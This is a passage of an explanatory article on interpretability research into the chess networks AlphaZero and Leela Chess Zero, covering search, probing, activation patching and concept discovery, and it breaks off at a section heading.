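# Look-ahead and new chess concepts inside AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

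## How do these chess networks choose a move, and how can one look inside them?

AlphaZero is a chess program that the AI company DeepMind presented in December 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games or opening theory, and it learned by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program that volunteers started in January 2018 to reproduce AlphaZero's method and are still improving.

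Both programs play better than any person. Engines had already beaten world champions before 2017, but programmers had written much of those engines' chess knowledge by hand, and anyone with the code could read it. The knowledge in AlphaZero and Leela is stored in millions of numbers that training adjusted, and a chess player would learn nothing from reading them. Researchers have therefore developed ways to examine the networks from the inside. They have asked whether the networks hold concepts that people use, such as king safety, whether they hold useful concepts that people lack, and whether they work out future moves internally before producing the present one.

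### From a position to a move

Each program has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a position and produces two outputs in a single calculation. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) writes this as (p, v) = f(z₀), where z₀ encodes the position. The first output, p, gives a probability for each legal move. The part of the network that produces it is called the policy network, or simply the policy. The second output, v, predicts the game's result and comes from the value head. In AlphaZero, v is one number between −1 and 1, while Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

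The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), is a conventional program that runs outside the network and calls it again and again. It starts from the position on the board and follows a move, then a reply, and so on until it arrives at a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once. The search then passes the predicted result back along the path, updates the average result of every move on it, and begins again from the top. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain, a move attracts more visits if the policy gives it a high probability or if the positions behind it have turned out well. In AlphaZero the search follows the move with the highest value of

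Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P its probability from the policy, n the number of visits to this move, N the number of visits to all moves together, and c a weighting factor. The second term is large for a move that the policy favours and the search has neglected, and it shrinks with each visit. When the search stops, the engine plays the move with the most visits. That move need not be the policy's first choice. A queen sacrifice to which the policy gives 2% will receive few visits at first, but if the positions behind it look won, Q rises and the visits accumulate.

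Training uses the same search. The program plays games against itself, choosing every move with MCTS, and the network then learns from those games. If the search spent 600 visits on a position, with 420 going to one move, 150 to another and 30 to a third, the policy's targets for those moves are 70%, 25% and 5%. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ π(a) log p(a), where π(a) is a move's share of the visits and p(a) is the probability the policy gave it. The cross-entropy is smallest when the two agree. The value head's target is the final result of the game.

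A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn provides better training targets for the next network. In the AlphaZero training run that McGrath and colleagues examined, the network was updated one million times. Each update used 4,096 positions from a store of the latest million, with at most 30 from any one game. After every 1,000 updates, the newest network took over generating games.

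The policy is therefore trained to predict the outcome of a search. In one pass, without trying out any moves, the network has to approximate what MCTS found by examining hundreds of continuations. Training rewards a close match regardless of how the network computes it, so the network could learn a large set of rules of thumb or a compact way of calculating future moves.

### Two ways to build the network

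AlphaZero's network is convolutional, a design best known from image recognition. It treats the board as an 8 by 8 image and combines each square with its immediate neighbours. The network's body has 20 residual blocks, each with two convolutions. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to its input. If z_d are the activations after block d, then z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d), where f_d(z_d) is the correction. Activations are the numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input, and researchers read and alter them to look inside the network.

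Convolutions are not ideal for chess because each step passes information only between neighbouring squares. A bishop on a1 attacks h8 if the diagonal is open, but information takes seven steps to travel between those corners. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, any two squares can exchange information directly, and Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, prefer it for this reason. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, ran the Leela engine with a transformer and with a convolutional network of nearly the same size. The transformer version was over 100 Elo points stronger at each of three time controls. On the Elo scale, the usual rating scale in chess, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

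The Leela network most important to research on look-ahead is an earlier transformer labelled T82-768x15x24h, described in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, much as a language model treats each word or piece of a word. At every layer, each square has its own list of 768 numbers, which at the start encodes the piece on the square, castling rights and similar facts.

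Squares exchange information through attention heads, and each layer has 24 of them. For a given position, a head computes a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, which determines how much information one square receives from the other. The whole network has 360 heads and computes about 1.5 million weights per position.

At the end, the network computes two vectors for each square, a source vector for moves that start there and a target vector for moves that end there. The score for moving from e2 to e4 is the dot product of e2's source vector and e4's target vector. The network discards the scores of illegal moves and converts the rest into probabilities.

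This layout helps researchers study the network because facts about a square enter at that square's token, and a move's score depends on only two squares. The design doesn't force the layers in between to keep information about h4 at h4's token. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the trained network does roughly this, and they based their experiments on that guess.

Two details of T82 affect how far results about it generalize. Its developers trained it on games that an earlier Leela network had played with MCTS, rather than on its own games, so its training targets were of the same kind as in self-play but came from a different network's search. The original T82 also takes the last eight board positions as input. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to use only the current position, because their experiments alter single pieces and a matching false history would have been hard to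 construct. The retrained version was as strong as the original.

### How strong is the network without the search?

When people call AlphaZero or Leela superhuman, they are describing the network and the search together. In December 2017 AlphaZero, using MCTS for every move, played 100 games against Stockfish 8, then one of the strongest engines, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Nearly all the interpretability research concerns the network alone, which is a much weaker player.

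*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference in a tournament between engines and on 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. "Policy alone" means the program plays the move with the highest probability. "Value head alone" means it tries each legal move and picks the one that leads to the position with the best evaluation.

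| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 MCTS simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela T82, policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela T82, value head alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela T82, 400 MCTS simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
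| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

Even a small search of 400 simulations adds 566 points to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's. On the Elo formula, Leela with search would score about 96 points out of 100 against its own bare policy. (The article lists T82 as a convolutional network. Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues, who worked with its internals, describe the transformer set out above.)

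These figures compare the programs only with one another. The best evidence of how they compare with people comes from Lichess, a free chess site with its own ratings. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot there that played with a Leela policy and no search, using a slightly smaller network than T82, and reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games. They judge this to be clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues put the T82 policy on the same site and got lower ratings of 2306 in bullet, the fastest kind of game, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. Lichess ratings of programs depend heavily on their opponents, so neither set of figures is precise, but both are consistent with a policy that is very strong and not superhuman.

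The transformer in the table shows how strong a network can get without searching during play. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the one with the highest. On Lichess it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

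The higher rating includes some help from Stockfish, an engine that searches. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network tended to make no progress because many moves looked equally winning, so its makers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves to finish the game.

Memorisation cannot explain the result, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data. It is not yet known what the network does instead. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in small models while keeping the number of parameters fixed, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A step-by-step calculation would need several layers, so the gain from depth is compatible with some form of internal search, but many other computations also benefit from depth.

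Networks that play without search have since become stronger. Monroe and colleagues trained a Leela transformer with 191 million parameters. It reached a rating of 2374 using only its policy and 2466 using its value head, on a scale that sets the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues at 2299. Playing from the policy takes about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the older network.

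Stockfish leads among full engines, combining a very fast search with a small neural network that evaluates positions. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main competition for such programs, it beat a newcomer named Reckless 59 to 41 in the final of the January–April 2026 season (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela, the usual finalist, came third in the qualifying league with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and Reckless with 34 (Chessdom, *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*). Leela reached the final of the championship's cup competition in November 2026, where it won four games against Stockfish, lost five and drew 15.

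### Heuristics, look-ahead and internal search

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The best line of play for both sides from a position is its principal variation, which here is knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4. A "move" in this literature is one action by one player, so the rook move is the 3rd move although it is only White's second. A move's target square is the square on which the piece lands, so the 1st-move target square is g6 and the 3rd-move target square is h4.

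A policy network could come to give knight to g6 a high probability in several ways. It might apply a heuristic, a rule that depends only on features of the current position. For example, forcing moves near the enemy king are often good, and a network that had learned enough such patterns might pick the knight move without representing anything about the rook.

Look-ahead also requires the network to represent a future move, in this case rook to h4, and to use that representation in choosing the present move. Internal search further requires it to follow several alternative lines, such as the knight sacrifice and a quieter first move, and compare where they lead. Both terms refer to what happens within a single pass through the network. MCTS also looks ahead and compares lines, but it does so outside the network, with code that people wrote.

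Since all of these can end in the same move, neither playing strength nor puzzle scores can tell them apart.

### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a piece of information out of a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that gives each position a score. One example is the bishop pair, meaning one bishop on the light squares and one on the dark, which chess players consider an advantage. The score is 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 if it does not. To look for this concept at layer 10, for example, researchers run many positions through the network, record the activations z at that layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·z + b) is close to the right score, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe does not change the network. If the probe is accurate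 on positions not used in the fitting, the information is present at that layer in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

That result may have one of two less interesting explanations. The probe may be computing the answer itself from the input, or it may be using features that even an untrained network would provide. Researchers check for this by fitting the same probe to the raw input and to a network with random parameters. The result is evidence about what training produced only if the probe does better on the trained network than on both of these.

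The other explanation, that information can be present in a network without affecting its output, is harder to exclude. In a residual network, each block adds to what it receives, so facts about the position can persist from layer to layer even if no later computation uses them. A probe that finds the bishop pair at layer 10 does not show whether the policy would have chosen a different move without that information. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their own method shows correlation, not causation.

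To find out what information a network uses, one has to change its activations and see how the output changes. Activation patching does this with two nearly identical positions. In the puzzle above, Jenner and colleagues change what stands on h6, after which Leela no longer chooses knight to g6. They run the altered position through the network and store the activations. Then they run the original position, but at one layer they replace the 768 numbers on one square, for instance h4, with the stored ones, and run the remaining layers as usual. If the probability of knight to g6 falls sharply, the original activation on h4 contained information that differed between the two positions and that the output depended on. With 64 squares and 15 layers, there are 960 possible replacements for each puzzle.

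If the difference between the two positions changes everything, as a missing queen does, patching almost any square will have an effect and the experiment will reveal little. A large effect also doesn't show what information the activation encodes. The activation on h4 might encode "the rook gives mate here", or only that h4 is badly defended.

Researchers measure the effect of an intervention in log odds. If a move has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Jenner and colleagues report a fall of 1.88, which divides the odds by e^1.88, or about 6.6. For a move at 50%, the odds fall from 1 to 0.153, which is a probability of about 13%. The same fall takes a move from 90% to 58%, but from 99% only to 94%. Log odds are useful because they can show a large effect on a move that the network strongly favours, even when its probability hardly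 changes. For the same reason, a large fall in log odds does not always mean that the network would play a different move.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. In the puzzle, one could zero the single weight in an attention head through which g6 receives information from h4. If the log odds of the knight move drop, this suggests that the network was relying on that route. If they do not, the network may not have been using the route, or the same information may have reached g6 through another head. The log odds can also drop for reasons unrelated to chess, because zeroing a component may give later layers combinations of numbers that never occurred in training. The usual safeguard is to ablate something comparable, such as the head's other 4,095 weights or the same connections from a random square, and see whether the log odds drop as much.

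## Does AlphaZero represent the chess concepts that people use?

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, and its training did not reward it for describing positions as people do. It could therefore have become strong using features that no player would recognise. If it learned concepts like king safety, mobility and the value of a rook anyway, researchers can use them to describe its network. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, carried out the study on which most later work builds.

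### Fitting a probe to every layer

McGrath and colleagues needed concepts that a computer could score in any position. They took 93 from Stockfish 8. This version of the engine has no neural network and evaluates a position by adding up terms that programmers wrote, such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 functions, mostly for more specific features, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, whether a pawn is pinned to its king, or whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen.

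The researchers took 100,000 games played by people from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and selected up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe and 30,000 more to test it. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left 50,363 positions for the rarest concept. They gave every version of the network positions from this collection, so a change in a probe's score could not come from a change in the kind of chess being played.

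After each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks, a position corresponds to 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. For a numerical concept the probe is a weighted sum, g(z) = w·z + b. For a yes-or-no concept it is the same sum passed through σ. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where cₙ is the concept's score in position n. The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero, so that the probe relies on a small part of the activations. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidents of the sample. The penalty also keeps the probe simple, and this matters because a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the concept for itself. The researchers chose λ, the strength of the penalty, by checking the probes on separate positions.

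They scored numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. An r² of 0.75 means the squared errors add up to a quarter of what guessing the average would give. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, which gives 0.8 to a probe that is right 90% of the time.

McGrath and colleagues then repeated the fitting for every layer and for versions of the network saved at different points in training. They plotted the results for each concept on a grid, with layers along one axis and training steps along the other. They call this a what-when-where plot because it shows what concept the network represents, when in training the concept appeared, and where in the network it is represented.

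Two edges of the grid serve as baselines, the raw input at layer 0 and the untrained network at training step 0. If a probe can read a concept at layer 0, the concept is available without any computation by the network. One example is the number of pieces each side has, which McGrath and colleagues could read from the input and from every layer, at every stage of training. The untrained network is a useful comparison because even random weights mix the input into thousands of new combinations, some of which may happen to correlate with a concept.

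As a third baseline, the researchers trained probes on randomly labelled positions, to check whether a probe has so many weights that it can separate any group of positions from any other. These probes scored zero on the test positions at every layer and every step, which rules that out.

The network's input shows where the pieces stand and whose turn it is. Everything else about the position follows from these, so the network can't add information. A rising score therefore means that the network has rearranged the information to make it easier to extract with a weighted sum.

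### When and where the concepts appear

In many of the plots, scores stay low throughout the network for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rise quickly. In the trained network, they climb from layer to layer until about layer 10 and then level off. A second training run, from different random weights, gave very similar plots. Even Stockfish's total evaluation, which combines all its terms, reached an r² above 0.75 by layer 10 from 64,000 steps onwards.

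Probes become more accurate in later layers partly because each convolution connects only neighbouring squares. Probes on the earliest layers can therefore detect a possible capture only when the two pieces are close together.

AlphaZero's weights are not public, so nobody outside DeepMind can repeat these measurements on the same network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) applied the method to an older family of Leela networks with almost the same architecture as AlphaZero's. They probed 12 saved versions for eight concepts and for random labels. The networks first came to represent being in check, then threats to either queen. Hammersborg and Strümke report a "striking similarity" between their plots and AlphaZero's, though they compared the plots by eye, and the training steps of the two programs do not correspond exactly.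 The replication still makes it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to DeepMind's training runs.

A few concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as one's bishop, had low scores everywhere. Many of these concerned pawns, possibly because there are so many pawns that a probe limited to a few weights cannot cover them all.

The results for "threats" were stranger. Stockfish's term of that name adds up bonuses for undefended enemy pieces, safe pawn advances that attack something valuable, and similar features. As AlphaZero trained, the agreement between its activations and this term grew and later fell. In the well-trained network, the agreement peaked at an early layer and dropped sharply in the later ones. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or recoded it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. AlphaZero may also have come to weight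 each threat differently than Stockfish's programmers did. Probes for narrower threats, such as a possible capture of the queen, remained accurate, so the network was still detecting threats.

In the engine Stockfish, the programmers' formula seems to be at fault. Version 14.1 evaluated positions with both a hand-written formula and a small neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two on 100,000 positions. The best weighted sum of the formula's terms explained less than half of the variance in the network's evaluations. King safety contributed less than a quarter as much to explaining the network's evaluations as to explaining the formula's.

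Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the network and the hand-written formula for king safety favoured opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once, while the network judged the attack more realistically. They concluded that the network has a better way of evaluating king safety than the formula. A low probe score can therefore mean either that the network lacks a concept or that the formula used to represent the concept is poor.

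### Piece values and openings

Probes look for concepts in the activations. McGrath and colleagues also examined how concepts relate to what the network puts out. They predicted the value head's estimate v from the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, using the formula

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

where c lists the five differences and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the value of a piece in pawns. Chess books teach 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. AlphaZero's values approached these numbers by 128,000 steps, though nobody had told it that pieces have values at all.

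The researchers then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material became a significant predictor of v after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became significant after 8,000 steps but gained substantial weight only from about 32,000, when the probes for them also began to succeed.

Kramnik reached a similar chronology by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, 100 for each pairing, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps had a crude grasp of material and the one from 32,000 a solid one. The later version won all 100 games between the two. He judged that the main advance by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and that the version from 128,000 was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. His impressions are hard to quantify, but they don't depend on probes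 or on Stockfish's definitions.

AlphaZero's opening play developed in the same period. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the total probability that its policy gave to four standard replies to White's king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the network could recognise good openings once it had the concepts of material and mobility, but the only evidence for this is that the two developments coincided.

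Separate training runs of AlphaZero developed strong preferences for different opening moves. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, White attacks a knight with a bishop. Black's two main answers are the Berlin defence, which brings out the other knight, and a pawn move to a6 that challenges the bishop. Experts today consider them about equally good. Two of four training runs gave the Berlin defence 92.8% and 88.9% of the probability, while the other two gave the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%.

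AlphaZero's opening play also developed differently from that of humans. AlphaZero began training with all 20 first moves about equally likely and gradually favored fewer of them, while recorded human play began with an overwhelming preference for moving the king's pawn and became more varied over five centuries. The comparison is loose, because the human record consists mostly of games by experts, while AlphaZero's includes games from the start of its training.

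### A hint of look-ahead

The probe for Stockfish's total evaluation made some large errors, and McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05%, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12.

Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's queen and White can recapture. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board, so it scores White as a queen behind. This doesn't hurt Stockfish's play, because its search continues through a series of captures before it applies the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture without searching further in order to predict the result of the game. The probe was trained to match Stockfish's score, but its inputs were activations that already reflected the recapture.

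McGrath and colleagues state that this example was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, and that they did not adjust the cutoff. They found a second hint in the concept "mate threat", which is true when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. The score for this concept kept rising through the later layers. They concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead, and suggested that it learned to do so because the policy was trained to predict the results of search.

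Both findings have a simpler explanation. Whether a queen is attacked is a feature of the current position. A network could learn the heuristic that attacked queens are worth little without representing the capture as a future event, just as a player may see at a glance that a piece is lost.

The comparison of Stockfish's two evaluations supports this reading. Pálsson and Björnsson found that Stockfish's neural network recognises forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the old formula could handle only with the help of a search. The network is shallow and has no policy output, so recognising these tactics does not require training a policy. The queen captures show that AlphaZero's activations contain the consequences of some immediate moves, but not whether the network computes those consequences by following a line of play. Later work on Leela addressed that question by testing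 for particular future moves.

### Does a readable concept matter to the network?

A probe may succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the concept it was fitted to. Testing it on new positions does not help if the correlation holds there too. Researchers could try to separate the two by editing positions, but changing one chess concept can affect others. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving it out of reach of capture exposes the king to check. Researchers could instead alter the activations that the probe reads, but this might create combinations that never occur in play. McGrath and colleagues discuss both methods but did not use either.

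Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured how much a concept matters by retraining Stockfish's network several times, each time removing every training position in which one concept was present. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the positions. The version trained without positions in which only one side had a queen was 31.6 Elo points weaker. Removing positions in which only one side had a pair of bishops lowered the engine's strength by 21.7 points. The drop was 11.7 points for a pair of rooks and 10.0 for a pair of knights. For an irrelevant concept, having five pawns on dark squares, the drop was 1.8 points, within the margin of error.

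Probe accuracy followed these losses only roughly. The correlation was 0.69 for linear probes, which could easily arise by chance with six concepts. Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishop pair was worth twice as much to the engine. For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on the network that had never trained on positions with the concept as on the one that had. A probe can evidently detect a concept that the network had no opportunity to learn about.

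Two of their results are relevant to the methods used for AlphaZero. Subtracting the probe's score on an untrained network (training step 0) did not make probe accuracy a better guide to importance. Subtracting its score on the restricted network did, raising the correlation with importance to 0.92 when the probe was itself a small neural network. This requires retraining from scratch for every concept, which is feasible for Stockfish's small network but would take a great deal of compute for AlphaZero.

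The other result is that a linear probe's accuracy can fall even when the network has not dropped the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress chess positions into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. As training went on, linear probes on those numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen, while the reconstructed positions showed this with growing or perfect accuracy. The reconstruction had no other source, so the information had to be in the 32 numbers.

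### What happens in the deeper layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report such a decline as their main result in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied the 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations. They used positions that experts had already labelled by strategic theme: control of the centre, knight outposts, open files and diagonals, pawn play in the centre, and pawn advances on either wing. They fitted three kinds of probe for these concepts at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15.

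In the early layers, the best probes recognised well-defined themes with 80–85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, where 50% is chance. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift from human-like to alien representations, and argue that the representations useful for winning games diverge from those that people can understand.

The decline looks reliable because all three kinds of probe show it, but the interpretation goes well beyond that result. A network could use control of the centre to reach an evaluation and then not need to keep it in readable form, or it could keep it in a form that these probes miss. The third probe, a small neural network that reads the activations of all 79 tokens, should have been best at finding scattered information, and in principle it could have imitated the simpler probes, which read only one token. It scored lowest, at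 57–67% on standard chess, which suggests that it was hard to fit on so few positions. The study also reports no baseline from the raw input or from an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the early accuracy comes from what the network learned.

Lomasov and colleagues also asked whether the concepts survive outside familiar positions. In Chess960, a variant with the usual rules of movement, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless. Experts selected and labelled 240 positions from strong players' games, 40 for each theme. These are the results for the most accurate kind of probe:

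| Theme | Fitted and tested on standard chess | Fitted on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Fitted and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Advance of the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Advance of the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
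| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in probe accuracy from standard chess to Chess960 as 10–20% and attribute it to memorised patterns, but their figures for all three kinds of probe show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. With 40 examples of each theme, chance alone can move a result by several points. A probe fitted to standard positions may also fail on unfamiliar ones even if the network represents the theme in both. Fitting the probe on Chess960 should remove that problem, but it leaves so few positions for fitting that low scores would be expected anyway. Accuracy stayed above 70% for every theme when probes fitted to standard positions were tested on Chess960, which may be the more notable result.

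In AlphaZero, most concepts levelled off in the later layers and only some declined, so the general fading that Lomasov and colleagues found does not hold for all chess networks. An ablation experiment also counts against a simple link between greater strength and the loss of human concepts. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) used Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a rating given as an input. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, measured the change in the raw score of a knight move that attacks king and queen together, and used these effects to compute the average depth of the heads that mattered. As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, that average moved 0.88 layers deeper, so this textbook tactic depended more on the deeper layers at higher skill. The shift was about 0.5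 layers for similar forks by other pieces and 0.2 to 0.3 for blunders. Maia-3 learned from human games, however, so the result is weak evidence about which concepts a self-taught network would form.

All these experiments start from a list of concepts that people drew up, so they cannot detect anything missing from it. McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to do without such a list, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. It approximates the 256 activations on each square as a sum of 36 recurring patterns, called factors. Applied to each of 20 blocks, it gives 720 factors, and a researcher can display on a board where each one is active.

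Some of the factors were easy to interpret. One showed the diagonal moves available to a player, and in the first layer it reached no further than three squares. Another, in layer 3, counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. The researchers based these readings on inspecting sample positions and had not tested them by intervention. They could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. The scores for human concepts also stop rising at about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues therefore concluded that the human concepts they used mainly describe the earlier part of the network, and that understanding the rest would require new methods for discovering concepts.

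## How were concepts absent from human chess extracted from AlphaZero?

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) started from the lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose and the ones it passed over, because a list of human ideas would not include concepts that nobody has named. Several of them had also worked on the earlier probing study. They published a revised account, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025, but many of the technical details appear only in the 2023 preprint.

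Schut and colleagues describe their aim with two overlapping circles, M for what the machine knows and H for what people know. The overlap, M∩H, contains ideas that both have, such as the value of a rook. H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. Their example from M−H is move 37 of the champion Lee Sedol's second game against AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

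A program can outplay people because it calculates more, reasons in new ways with familiar knowledge, or has knowledge that people lack. Schut and colleagues set aside the first explanation and call the other two superhuman knowledge, so they count a new way of combining old ideas as a discovery.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that the concept helps someone solve a task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. They represent a concept as a vector v, with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. If a position produces the activations z, the dot product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. This assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and they acknowledge that the method would miss any concept that doesn't.

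### Choosing what to compare

The researchers looked for what AlphaZero learned late by comparing the finished network with a version from 512,000 training steps, about halfway through training. The earlier version was 75 Elo points weaker, so the finished network would score about 61% against it. In 1,308 of AlphaZero's games, the researchers found 3,974 positions in which the two versions' policies ranked different moves first.

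They ran MCTS on such positions and compared the line that the search preferred with an inferior line from the same search, one with a lower estimated result or fewer visits. The lines were up to 5 or 10 moves long. The thresholds were a gap of 0.20 in the estimate and 10% in the visits. These thresholds remove pairs of about equally good lines, where AlphaZero may have chosen arbitrarily.

In one of the positions, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A single position can't show what AlphaZero gains from the retreat, so Schut and colleagues looked for "dynamic concepts", which distinguish sequences of positions.

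Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the inferior one. To find a concept, the researchers solve this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here d is the number of activations in the layer and T is the length of the line. The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. The researchers reverse the inequalities for a plan that avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. If the concept concerns only the player carrying out the plan, they use only every second step. Minimising the sum of absolute values pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, as the penalty on the earlier probes did.

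Comparing the preferred line with only one inferior line leaves many possible explanations for the preference. The researchers therefore add inferior lines that follow the preferred line for one or more moves before departing from it. A vector that registers only the first move of the plan will fail these comparisons.

### A small worked example

Suppose a layer has only three activations and the lines are two moves long. Subtracting the inferior line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 0, −1) after the first move and (1, 3, 0) after the second. Suppose also that the preferred line must score higher by a margin of at least 1. The conditions are then

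2v₁ − v₃ ≥ 1

v₁ + 3v₂ ≥ 1

The solution is v = (1/2, 1/6, 0), whose absolute values add up to 2/3. It meets both conditions exactly, since 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 = 1. The third activation gets no weight because v₁ has the same effect with half the weight. The vector (1, 0, 0) also meets both conditions and uses only one activation, but its sum is larger, at 1. The method therefore tends to find vectors with few nonzero entries, but not always the one with the fewest.

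This example adds a margin to the published formula, which requires only that one score be greater than or equal to the other. As printed, the problem always has the zero vector (0, 0, 0) as its solution, because that vector gives every line a score of 0, which satisfies all the inequalities, and no vector has a smaller sum. The preprint's appendix names the Python library used, cvxpy, and lists many settings, but it mentions neither a margin nor any other condition to exclude this solution. Schut and colleagues presumably used one. The size of a margin would not matter, because doubling it doubles every entry of v and leaves the direction unchanged.

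The real problem has a much higher ratio of unknowns to inequalities than the example. Schut and colleagues' layer 19, the last in the main body of the network, has 16,384 activations, while a ten-move line with a handful of inferior branches yields a few dozen inequalities at most. With so many more unknowns than inequalities, some vector will nearly always fit, whatever AlphaZero's reason for preferring the line. The vector will also be sparse, because a solution never needs more nonzero entries than there are inequalities. Finding a sparse vector that fits is therefore very weak evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues expected many of their candidates to represent familiar ideas or to apply to just one position, so they designed two filters to remove these.

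### Do such vectors generalise?

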